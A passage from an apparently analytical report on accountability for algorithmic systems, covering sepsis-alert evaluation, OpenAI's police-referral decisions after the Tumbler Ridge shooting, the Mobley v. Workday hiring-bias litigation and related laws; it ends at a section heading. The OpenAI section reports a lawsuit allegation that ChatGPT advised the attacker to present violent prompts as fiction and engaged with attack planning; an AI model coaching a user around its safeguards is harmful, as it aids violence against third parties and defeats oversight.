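A live alert changes the data a hospital uses to judge it. Suppose a model flags 1,000 patients, of whom 200 would develop sepsis without early treatment. Staff respond to the alerts and prevent 100 of those cases. The hospital therefore records sepsis in 10% of flagged patients instead of 20%, and the prevented cases make the model look half as accurate as it was.

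Retraining on these records can harm patients. The retrained model learns that such patients have a 10% risk and may score them below the alert threshold. If it does, staff get no warning about the next 1,000 such patients, 200 of whom develop sepsis. Adding treatment to the model's inputs is not an easy fix, because the model might again learn to rely on doctors' suspicions.

The distortion can also make a model look better than it is. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if doctors order a culture and give antibiotics. If an alert prompts those orders, a patient with failing organs can be counted as a sepsis case even if something other than infection caused the organ failure. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results. They found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the second model went live, which is somewhat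 reassuring, but prevented cases could have offset extra diagnoses.

Running a model silently before launch, as Mass General Brigham and Tufts did, avoids both distortions, but the results go out of date. After launch, a hospital can keep a comparison group in which the model makes predictions that nobody sees. Sjövall and Persson (2022), in *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients*, did this in a trial of another algorithm in Malmö, Sweden. The algorithm scored all 305 intensive care patients, who were randomly assigned to care with or without alerts. The hidden scores show how accurate the algorithm is when it cannot influence treatment, and comparing the two groups can show whether the alerts help.

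Wong and colleagues considered silent testing of both Epic models infeasible because their hospitals depended on the alerts for care. Hiding all alerts would be hard to justify if they save lives, but nobody has shown that the second model's alerts do. A hospital could limit the risk by randomising alerts only for patients whose scores are close to the threshold, where the case for an alert is weakest. Counting deaths among all admitted patients, as SCREEN did, would also help because that number doesn't depend on whom doctors diagnose with sepsis.

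The published results may describe an older system, as with Penda's tool. San Diego's researchers have since added a language model that considers alternative diagnoses when COMPOSER is uncertain, as *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* describes.

### Who answers for a wrong alert

Epic defines the inputs and design of its second model. The hospital supplies the local training data, sets the alert threshold and decides who receives alerts, and a clinician decides whether to treat. If the model misses a case, the clinician still has a duty to look for sepsis, so a patient harmed by the delay would normally sue the clinician or the hospital for negligence. A dismissed alert may be worse for the clinician than no alert, because it leaves a record that someone received a warning, and a jury might see that record without hearing about the many false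 alarms the clinician had dismissed that week.

Epic's public replies have tended to place responsibility on its customers. In 2021 it pointed to the alert threshold, which hospitals choose. In 2026 a spokesperson told the health technology reporter Anuja Vaidya that Epic already advises customers to validate and customise its models locally. This is good advice, but it leaves each hospital to find faults that may be common to all of them.

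The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some of this software as medical devices. Under a 2016 law, software that advises clinicians is exempt if, among other conditions, the clinicians can independently review the basis for its advice. A sepsis score fits this exemption poorly because a nurse cannot retrace how a large set of decision trees produced it and has little time to try. In 2022, FDA guidance listed sepsis alarm software as an example of a device. Epic's first model had already spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance.

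HospiMedica International's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026) reports that the FDA has cleared TREWS. Clearance gives hospitals an outside review of the product, but not of how it performs on their own patients. Local retraining adds to the problem because it produces a different model at each site. The FDA can approve a developer's plan for such changes in advance, but someone still has to measure the results at each hospital.

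Many hospitals do not test their predictive models on their own data. In the American Hospital Association's 2023 survey, 61% of hospitals that used predictive models said they had tested them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% said they had tested them for bias. These figures may overstate how much testing hospitals do, because a hospital could say yes after testing one model once.

*AI Monitoring*, from the non-profit Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI), reports that most health systems lack the staff and money for comprehensive monitoring and rely on manual audits and periodic reviews. Some now make a clinician, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model. IHI recommends deciding in advance which results should trigger a fresh review of whether to keep the tool. For a sepsis model, the number of false alarms per true case would be a sensible measure,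 since staff can measure it within weeks, whereas a change in deaths could take years to detect.

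## OpenAI: when a flagged user is reported to the police

OpenAI scans ChatGPT conversations for signs that a user may be planning violence, and reports a small number of users to the police. In June 2025 it banned the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a Canadian teenager who had described scenes of gun violence, but did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed two family members at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school before killing herself.

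### Who decided not to call the police

OpenAI's vice-president of global policy described how the company handled the case in a letter to Canada's AI minister on 26 February (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, an automated system detected the user's account, and human reviewers then considered whether the user had broken OpenAI's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it saw no "credible and imminent planning".

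OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the steps more fully. Software flags an account, and trained reviewers read the flagged exchange and the conversation around it. They can dismiss the case, escalate it or ban the user. OpenAI investigates a limited number of cases more deeply, using structured criteria, and notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. Users can appeal a ban, but OpenAI describes no way to appeal a referral to the police, and a user might not know about the referral until officers arrive.

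The parties dispute who made the final decision in June 2025 not to contact the police. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's summary of Wall Street Journal reporting, says that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and that some wanted to contact the Canadian police, but the company's leaders decided against it. Mark Stacey, whose wife was the educational assistant, alleges in a lawsuit that OpenAI's investigations team recommended a referral and was overruled twice. British Columbia's government alleges that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among those who overruled the staff. According to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning* (2026), OpenAI denies both that Altman was involved and that it was protecting its image or valuation.

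Neither O'Leary's letter nor the April post says who makes the final decision on a referral. If the allegations are right, the people who had studied the conversations wanted to call the police, and people less familiar with them refused. Those who refused may have had a good reason, such as treating similar cases alike, but outsiders can't judge that without knowing who decided and why.

After the ban, Van Rootselaar opened a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI's system for detecting returning users missed. OpenAI found it only after her name became public. Stacey alleges that ChatGPT advised Van Rootselaar to present violent prompts as fiction, and that its last message to her came on the day of the attack, in a conversation titled "School Shooting Timing".

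### The referral test before and after the attack

In June 2025 OpenAI's policy required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as Edelson quotes it. The test in the April 2026 post is almost the same but omits "serious physical". The larger change is that reviewers can now find such a risk even if the user has not discussed a target, a method and a time. Mental health and behavioural experts also help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account if it discovered the account today.

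At least part of this change seems to have come before the attack, since O'Leary dated the work with outside experts to "several months ago". If OpenAI had already relaxed its criteria by the autumn, it could have applied them to accounts it had banned for violence. That would probably have taken little work because staff had already read those cases, and it might have led OpenAI to report this account to the police before February.

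The word "imminent" is a problem. The attack came almost eight months after the ban, so OpenAI may have been correct in June that nothing was imminent. Someone who dwells on shootings for months may be more dangerous than someone who makes an angry threat tonight, but the angry threat fits the word better. OpenAI kept the word, so if it would now refer the June account, it must be reading "imminent" quite loosely.

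O'Leary also promised Canada that OpenAI would set up direct contacts with Canadian police, work with the government on its referral criteria, and point distressed users to local services. It would also get better at detecting people who return after a ban, and periodically review the thresholds in its automated detection. The letter sets no deadlines or targets for any of this. DW reported that Altman later apologised for not alerting the police, and that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient".

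### What a lower threshold would do

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 20 of them will attempt a serious attack in the next year. Software flags 100,000 accounts, including those of 15 future attackers. Reviewers rank the flagged accounts by risk, and the company decides how far down the list to go. These numbers are invented:

| Accounts referred | Future attackers | Other people | Extra other people per extra attacker |
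|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 200 | 5 | 195 | 39 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 1,990 | 359 |
| 20,000 | 14 | 19,986 | 4,499 |
| 100,000 | 15 | 99,985 | 79,999 |

Each step down the list finds fewer attackers and reports to the police many more people who would never have attacked anyone. The same arithmetic explains false sepsis alarms, but attackers are far rarer than sepsis patients. Five attackers go unreported at every threshold because the software never flagged them.

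Whether 359 people per attacker is too many depends on what the police do. Suppose a police check prevents half of the attacks, and each attack would have killed two people. Increasing referrals from 200 to 2,000 would then save five lives. If each check is a short conversation at the door, the increase seems worthwhile. But if one in 20 checks leads to a wrongful detention, saving those five lives means wrongly detaining about 90 people.

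OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026. If it has 500 million users, that is a yearly rate of about one in 600,000 users, close to the strictest row of the table. So OpenAI might be able to refer several times as many people without overwhelming the police, if its reviewers can rank risks about as well as the invented reviewers.

The best argument for wider referral is that the police can check things a chatbot company can't, such as whether the person has guns or whether a school has raised concerns about them. The police can also decide to do nothing. A company that waits until it is confident from the chats alone will miss people who are obviously dangerous only when their chats are read alongside other records.

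But people also use ChatGPT to write crime fiction, make sense of the news and express anger they would never act on. A referral exposes those private conversations to the state, and armed officers can make a mental health crisis worse. People who fear a report may also stop confiding in the chatbot and miss its suggestions to get help. OpenAI says ChatGPT recommended professional help to Van Rootselaar more than 500 times. That advice did not prevent the attack, but it might help other users. The number of people who stop confiding is hard to estimate because they leave no record.

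Some dangerous users would switch to another AI service. According to OpenAI, Van Rootselaar received a series of cautious replies from ChatGPT and wrote that she would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. A low reporting threshold at one company may therefore achieve less than a common rule for all AI companies, though a common rule would still miss people who run a model on their own computer.

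### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out that the company did not say which countries received them, how many led to arrests, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that OpenAI also did not say how many accounts it banned.

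OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The authorities held the man for 54 days and released him on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He was therefore detained around 20 June, so this referral cannot be one of the 200 from the third quarter.

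His lawyer says he is not guilty and that OpenAI supplied his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators could not see whether the chatbot had encouraged him or treated the conversation as fiction. The referral would count the same in OpenAI's total whether it saved a child or put a man in jail for almost two months over words.

The company publishes more about other kinds of report. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, and 28 emergency government requests for user data, but gives no figure for violence referrals. Federal law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material that they find, and reviewers can usually recognise it on sight, whereas a violence referral is a prediction about a person. This helps explain why the numbers are so different, but it doesn't justify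 omitting the number of violence referrals.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026. According to Rijo, the company has not committed to including referrals by country or bans.

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, filed at least nine police reports in 2026 over threats to its staff and offices. Five concerned threats users made in conversations with Claude. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026) reports that the company handed over users' identities even when its own security staff doubted the threats. Brinsa's *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (2026) criticises the company for having no published threshold for reporting users to the police. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic reports threats against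 itself more readily than threats against strangers, as any company has an obvious reason to do.

### Measuring missed threats and wrongful reports

Some missed threats can be counted, because serious attacks become public and a company can then search for the attacker's accounts, as OpenAI did. A public body could ask every large developer to run this search after each attack, and publish how many attackers the companies had flagged, banned or referred to the police. The count would leave out attackers who used false names or a privately run model.

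A developer needs feedback from the police to learn about wrongful reports. The direct contacts that OpenAI promised Canada could carry information in both directions. But when a police visit prevents an attack, the report looks like a false alarm, just as early treatment can make a correct sepsis alert look wrong. Instead of relying on whether an attack followed, it would be more useful for officers to record what they found, such as a weapon or a written plan, and what they did about it. Developers should also learn of any injury or detention that follows a referral.

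OpenAI could measure internal disagreement without waiting for the police by counting how often its leaders reject recommendations to report a user. It could also have outside experts review those cases, along with a random sample of cases just below the threshold for reporting. If the allegations about June 2025 are true, such a review could have reopened the case within weeks.

Refusals are another possible signal. OpenAI says ChatGPT refused Van Rootselaar's prompts more than 1,800 times, and offers this as evidence that its safeguards worked. Each refusal may have withheld something harmful, but if many came after the first ban, they also gave OpenAI repeated opportunities to notice her return. Under safeguards announced in October, ChatGPT can end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may pause the account after several such endings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen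 safety*). Those endings could also prompt a human review.

### The lawsuits over a duty to warn

Victims and their families have brought 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. British Columbia filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province is seeking money for its recovery, including a replacement school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence.

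OpenAI first argued that the victims' cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It has also asked the American court to dismiss the litigation, arguing that it had no duty to warn anyone. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed this request weeks before a largely unredacted version became public on 7 December.

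American law does not generally require anyone to protect a stranger from a third person. The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff*, a 1976 case in which California's Supreme Court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect someone whom a patient seriously threatens. OpenAI argues that its position is different because a therapist knows the patient and is trained to judge such threats, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. The therapist's duty also depends on an identifiable victim, and OpenAI says that more than 10,000 of Van Rootselaar's messages mentioned neither the school nor any plaintiff.

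The plaintiffs can reply that OpenAI differed from an ordinary bystander because its staff had read the conversations and it had a procedure for calling the police. This argument is persuasive about what OpenAI should have done, but it could make bad law. If reading a conversation creates the duty, a developer can avoid liability by not reading conversations. A statute could solve this by requiring large developers both to monitor for serious threats and to report them.

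Other claims do not depend on a duty to warn. British Columbia accuses OpenAI of designing an unsafe product, according to TechSpot's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), and the victims accuse it of aiding and abetting the attack. These claims depend more on what ChatGPT wrote than on whether anyone called the police. OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote the conversations selectively.

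More of those conversations are now becoming public. British Columbia's attorney general said in September that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected a request to seal all the excerpts in the court filings, allowing redactions only for weapons instructions and references to third parties. She noted that the Canadian police had not asked for secrecy. A decision on the complete logs will come later, according to *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (Bot Mutiny, 2026).

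The court has not ruled on liability and will hear the motion to dismiss on 11 February 2027. OpenAI also denies a duty to warn in a Florida lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

### Canada's proposed law

Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. The bill would create a Digital Safety Commission and give chatbot companies a duty to act "responsibly". It would also set up crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). British Columbia welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted. Academics and legal experts warned that loopholes and slow implementation could weaken it, as جريدة البلاد's *كندا تسعى لتقييد روبوتات الدردشة بعد حادث إطلاق نار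 مميت في مدرسة* (2026) reports.

Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, said the bill's effectiveness would depend on how the details are worked out. For police referrals, the most important detail is the definition of a crisis protocol. A company could show a violent user a helpline number and call that a protocol, but doing so would have changed little in June 2025. A rule would address the failures in this case much more directly if it set a referral threshold and required companies to report missed attacks and the results of police checks to the commission.

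## Workday: who answers for a rejected job application

Large employers use Workday's software to collect, sort and reject job applications. In *Mobley v. Workday*, job applicants are suing Workday instead of those employers, alleging that its AI features discriminate by race, sex, age and disability. Workday may supply a score, but the employer, one of its thousands of customers, sends the rejection. In the Tumbler Ridge case, by contrast, OpenAI both flagged the user and decided whether to call the police. No court has decided whether Workday's software discriminates. The rulings so far concern whether a developer can be liable for hiring discrimination and which applicants can sue together.

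### Candidate Skills Match, Spotlight and Fetch

The applicants challenge three functions. Candidate Skills Match extracts the skills from a job posting and an applicant's resume and compares them. The recruiter sees a label of "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", or a note that the result is pending or the software could not produce one. Spotlight also measures how well an application matches the job. Fetch searches an employer's past applicants and suggests some of them to recruiters.

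Workday says two different companies built these functions and trained them on different data, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), a blog post about Workday's latest court filings. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) identifies Spotlight and Fetch as features of HiredScore, a screening product that Workday sells.

Each employer decides whether to switch the functions on and how to configure them. The plaintiffs' written statements cover about 600 employers, and Workday says only 112 of them had switched on any of the three. Many people who apply through Workday therefore never get an AI score. Applicants can't easily tell whether they were scored, because the label goes to the recruiter.

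### A hundred rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday since 2017 and that every employer turned him down. One job, at Hewlett Packard, closely matched the work he was already doing there as a contractor. He also applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 a.m. and got a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (2025) reports that he complained in June 2021 to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination. The agency dismissed his complaint in November 2022, and he sued Workday in February 2023.

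His main claim is disparate impact. A plaintiff must identify a specific hiring practice, show that a protected group does significantly worse under it, and show that the practice causes the difference. If software labeled 50% of applicants under 40 "strong" but only 30% of those over 40, that gap could support a claim even if nobody at the developer thought about age. The defendant could still win by justifying the practice, for example by showing that the gap comes from a skill the job requires.

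Mobley also accused Workday of discriminating on purpose. Judge Rita Lin dismissed that claim in 2024 because he offered no facts suggesting that Workday wanted a discriminatory result. Under the case law she applied, showing that Workday knew about the result would not be enough to prove intent.

Lin did let the disparate impact claim proceed. She compared Mobley's record to a hundred qualified applicants like him all failing at a single employer. His record may be enough to start a lawsuit, but it is weak statistical evidence. Black Information Network's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, which come from a Workday witness, of more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. An applicant with that chance each time would have about a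 1 in 2,700 chance of being rejected 100 times in a row. But if Mobley applied for popular jobs and had a 2% chance each time, he had a 13% chance of 100 rejections even without discrimination.

The rejection at 1:50 a.m. is better evidence that software made the decision, but it doesn't show that the software was Workday's AI. An employer can set a simple rule, such as rejecting anyone who lacks a required licence, and software can apply it at any hour.

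### When a developer is the employer's agent

Federal discrimination laws cover employers and employment agencies. Workday argued that, as a software vendor, it was neither, and the court dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024. He filed again with new legal theories, and in July Lin accepted one of them.

Lin agreed with Workday that it was not an employment agency. Such an agency finds workers for employers or jobs for workers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself. But the laws define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. She held that a company can be liable as an agent if an employer has delegated one of its traditional functions to that company, such as rejecting applicants or choosing whom to interview. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had done this.

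The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) contrasts Workday's software with a spreadsheet. If an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by birth date and rejects everyone over 40, the spreadsheet's maker is not the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet only carries out the employer's choice. Workday's software, if Mobley is right, takes part in choosing whom to reject. By the same logic, Workday would not be liable for a night-time rejection that came from the employer's own licence rule.

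Lin also gave Workday's lawyer a hypothetical in which a developer knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers don't know it does this. The lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about the screening to be liable for intentional discrimination. So without agent liability, it seemed that nobody would be liable for that discrimination.

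This is a strong argument for holding developers liable, but a higher court could reject it. Workday contends that the word "agent" makes employers liable for what their agents do, without making the agents themselves liable. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court above Lin's, has ruled that individual supervisors are not personally liable as agents, but it has not decided whether outside companies can be.

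Lin's distinction also applies differently to the three functions. A "low" label on an application looks like part of a decision to reject it. Fetch finds candidates for recruiters, which seems closer to the work of an employment agency. Lin dismissed the theory that Workday was an employment agency before Fetch was part of the case.

The EEOC supported Mobley when Workday moved to dismiss the case. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) notes that the agency later deleted the guidance it had cited. An April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give disparate impact cases a lower priority. Private lawsuits like this one therefore matter more, although private plaintiffs have less money and less power to obtain records than a federal agency.

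### From one applicant to a possible class of millions

On 16 May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval for the age discrimination claims to proceed as a collective action, a single lawsuit that people with similar claims must each sign up to join. It is open to people aged 40 or over who have applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations".

That phrase needed a definition because Workday said it makes no recommendations and the group therefore had no members. Under the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), an applicant qualifies if Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, the result was not a recommendation to hire, and either the employer received that result or Workday rejected the application automatically. A "low" label could count.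 Lin left the two sides to work out whether "good" or "fair" would count too.

Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a report by a law firm that represents employers, criticises Lin for giving more weight to Mobley's allegations than to Workday's evidence. She did so deliberately, because at this first stage a court asks only whether it is plausible that the other applicants are similar to Mobley. If so, the main consequence is that they are notified of the lawsuit. The court examines the evidence later, after the parties exchange documents. Lin reasoned that a higher standard at the start would reward a company for withholding its records.

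Workday warned that the notice might go to hundreds of millions of people, because employers had used its software to reject 1.1 billion applications during the period. Lin answered that widespread discrimination, if proved, would not justify keeping its victims uninformed. More than 15,000 people eventually joined.

Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Lin rejected this argument on 6 March 2026. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, calls Workday's arguments "sketchy" because courts have allowed such claims for years. But two federal appeals courts elsewhere have read the law as Workday does. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July Lin refused to let Workday appeal the issue to the Ninth Circuit immediately. The age claim could therefore go through a full trial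 and then fail on appeal, though the claims about race, sex and disability rest on other laws.

On 22 June 2026 Lin also allowed claims under California's discrimination law, including claims by people who live outside the state. Workday did not dispute that it designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday can be directly liable under this law for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customers are liable. That helps the plaintiffs because in 2024 Lin had dismissed an earlier California claim, that Workday had helped employers to discriminate, after Mobley failed to identify any such employer.

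On 14 September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify the case as a class action, which would typically include everyone who fits the class description unless they opt out. According to Black Information Network, the plaintiffs argue that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing staff, so that it learns to prefer applicants who resemble those staff. Workday disputes this. On 10 November it opposed the class action, which it says would cover millions of applicants, and asked Lin to break up the age collective. She will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If Workday wins both, applicants would have to sue individually, and few would find that worthwhile.

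### Whether a label is a decision

The plaintiffs mainly argue that employers have delegated screening to Workday's software. In support of that argument, Workday advertised on its website when they sued that the software could cut hiring time by "automatically dispositioning or moving candidates forward". Recruiters use "dispositioning" to mean recording an applicant's outcome, which is often a rejection.

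Workday describes itself in its November filings as a vendor "that made none of the decisions" in dispute. It argues that recruiters and managers decide whom to reject, so a court would have to judge separately for each job whether Workday acted as an agent. The company told HR Dive that its customers keep full control of hiring and that its technology considers only job qualifications.

Both descriptions could be accurate for different employers. Suppose 200 people apply for a job and 20 get a "strong" label. One recruiter reads all 200 applications and looks at the labels afterwards. Another reads only those 20 and rejects the other 180 unread. Both recruiters have full control in Workday's sense, but the second has in practice let the software reject 180 people. Even if employers could change the settings, that does not show that anyone checked the results.

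Lin's 2025 order partly avoids this problem. She wrote that applicants are harmed when they have to compete "on unequal footing", even if they would have been rejected anyway. The plaintiffs may therefore be able to obtain an order that Workday change its software without knowing what each recruiter did with the label. They would need that information to claim money, because an applicant who would not have got the job anyway has lost no wages.

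Workday's better argument against a single class is that the three functions are separate products. Evidence that Candidate Skills Match puts older applicants at a disadvantage would not show whether Spotlight does too. Lin could divide the applicants into groups by the function that scored them. That seems fairer than making each applicant sue alone, but it would require knowing which function scored each applicant.

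### Scores without ages

Workday says there is "no evidence" that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000 people in the collective. This objection is serious because people the software never scored have no claim, but it rests mainly on missing records. If applicants chose at random among the roughly 600 employers in the plaintiffs' statements, about 18% of their applications would go to one that had switched on a challenged function. Someone who applied to five employers would have a 64% chance of reaching at least one such employer, and someone who applied to ten would have an 87% chance. The real chances of being scored are probably lower, because an employer might have switched a function on only for some jobs or after the person applied. Even so, the software has probably scored many of the 15,000.

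Workday is better placed than the applicants to find out. It stores the data and told the court that it can see which customers have switched on AI functions and, with those customers' consent, what label an applicant received. Its contracts bar it from looking at applicants' confidential data unless a court orders it to. In January, the plaintiffs complained that Workday had handed over data late or incompletely, and that this had delayed nearly all their depositions, according to an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026).

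Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to say what caused the rejections, and did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not include it. This is a large gap in a case about age discrimination. Employers often ask applicants for their race and sex to keep compliance records, but avoid asking their age. Lin had suggested in 2025 that age could be estimated from graduation dates or work history. The estimates would be wrong for people who went to university late and missing for those who leave out the date, as some older applicants do to hide their age, but they should still be good enough to reveal a large difference between age groups.

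Workday's third point is that the applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that used the functions and from the nearly 500 that did not. This comparison proves little, because the applicants' accounts would look much the same even if the functions halved their chance of an interview. Suppose that older applicants get interviews for 10% of their applications where the functions are off and 5% where they are on. Someone who sends 20 applications to each kind of employer would on average get two interviews where the functions are off and one where they are on. The other 18 or 19 applications would end in rejection or silence. The difference would be easy to see in the employers' records. About 430 applications to each kind of employer would usually be enough to detect it, though more would be needed if results vary a lot between employers.

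Even then, the functions might not be the cause. These invented interview rates show why younger applicants belong in the comparison:

| | Over 40 | Under 40 | Older rate as a share of younger |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Function off | 8% | 10% | 80% |
| Function on | 5% | 10% | 50% |

Part of the gap between older and younger applicants exists without the software, perhaps because of recruiters' own preferences or differences in qualifications. The second row alone therefore doesn't show how much of the gap the software causes. The software might explain the drop from 80% to 50%, but so might differences between employers that buy AI screening and those that don't. Comparing each employer's results before and after it switched on a function would remove most of those differences.

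That analysis needs records from several sources:

| Record | Who has it |
|---|---|
| When each function was on, and for which jobs | Workday and the employer |
| The score or label, and the software version | Workday stores it, and the employer controls access |
| Whether a recruiter opened the application | The employer, if anyone recorded it |
| Who or what rejected it, and when | The employer's hiring records |
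| Age or graduation year | The applicant, and often the resume |

None of these is exotic, but no one party has all of them, a problem that also limited the pymetrics study.

An expert could run a cheaper test without hiring records by putting the same resumes through Candidate Skills Match twice, changing only the graduation year from 1995 to 2015. If the labels changed, that would be strong evidence that the software responds to age. If they did not, the test would rule out only direct use of the date, because older applicants might still get worse labels for using older names for the same skills.

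Workday says it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. It would help to know how Workday tests for age bias when its customers' records don't include applicants' ages. Bussing advises employers to monitor their hiring results by protected group, but adds that "the problem with looking is that you may also find problems". A company that finds a disparity and does nothing has created evidence against itself, but only a company that has found the disparity can fix it before thousands more people apply.

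### Kistler v. Eightfold: a right to see the score

In another lawsuit, applicants are seeking some of this information without having to prove discrimination. The plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, filed in California in January 2026, allege that Eightfold, which develops hiring software, produced profiles and scores about them without adequate disclosure. According to Mills, the case relies on consumer-reporting law, which is best known for covering credit reports.

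Under the federal version of that law, an employer that plans to reject someone because of a background report must first give the person a copy. The company that compiled the report must investigate any information the person disputes. If the same rules covered AI hiring scores, an applicant could see the score before the rejection became final and ask for corrections.

The main dispute will probably be whether a developer like Eightfold is a reporting agency. The law is aimed at companies that assemble information about people and supply it to others. A developer fits that description fairly well if it gathers facts about an applicant from outside sources, but less well if it only compares the applicant's own resume with a job posting on the employer's behalf.

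A right to see scores would have helped with one problem in *Mobley*, because applicants could have shown that the software scored them. Applicants could also catch plain mistakes, such as a missing degree. They could not detect a disparate impact from their own scores alone, because that requires knowing how other people did. An accurate resume can also get an unfair score, which leaves the applicant no factual error to correct. If thousands of applicants obtained their scores and shared them along with their ages, researchers could compare scores by age, which the *Mobley* data do not allow, though people who choose to share might not be typical.

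### Who pays under the contract

The law determines whom an applicant can sue, but the contract between the developer and the employer can determine who finally pays. It usually does this through an indemnity clause, in which one party promises to cover certain losses the other incurs.

Suppose an employer loses a discrimination case over a screening tool and owes $5 million. If the developer has agreed to cover such losses in full, the employer pays nothing in the end. If the contract caps that coverage at one year's fees of $300,000, the employer pays $4.7 million. A contract can also require the employer to cover the developer's losses from claims about how the employer configured or used the tool. Before *Mobley*, a developer could hope that applicants would sue only its customers. Now that applicants may sue it directly, it has more reason to ask for such a clause.

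An indemnity also works only if the company that gives it can pay. A small developer whose tool discriminates at 100 employers could face claims from all of them at once and go bankrupt. And if the developer covers the effects of the software while the employer covers the effects of its settings, the two may argue over whose choice led to the rejection, which is the question Workday has raised in court.

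Brian Patterson, a lawyer quoted by Bracewell (2025), says employers must treat AI tools like any other selection criteria and get assurances from developers that the tools have no disparate impact. He adds that most of these tools are "black boxes", which makes the required testing nearly impossible. An assurance may help an employer recover money later, but if the employer cannot check it, it does little to prevent discrimination. Employers also cannot rely on blaming the software, and Connecticut has explicitly ruled out that defence since October 2026.

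A better contract would let each party test the part it controls. The developer can compare scores across many employers, so it could take responsibility for disparities that appear with its standard settings. The employer chooses the cut-off and decides whether anyone reads the applications below it, so it could take responsibility for those choices. Both would have to keep the scores, settings and rejection records long enough for an applicant to bring a claim. The contract would also need to let the developer analyse applicants' data for bias, with privacy safeguards. Forbidding this analysis protects applicants' confidentiality but also hides evidence they would need.

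## New York City's bias audit law for hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain hiring software tested for bias every year and to publish the results. The city passed the law in 2021 and put it into effect in July 2023, becoming the first government in the world to require such audits of commercial software. The published results would give applicants there the kind of statistics that the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* lack, but few employers seem to have published any.

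### Which tools need an audit

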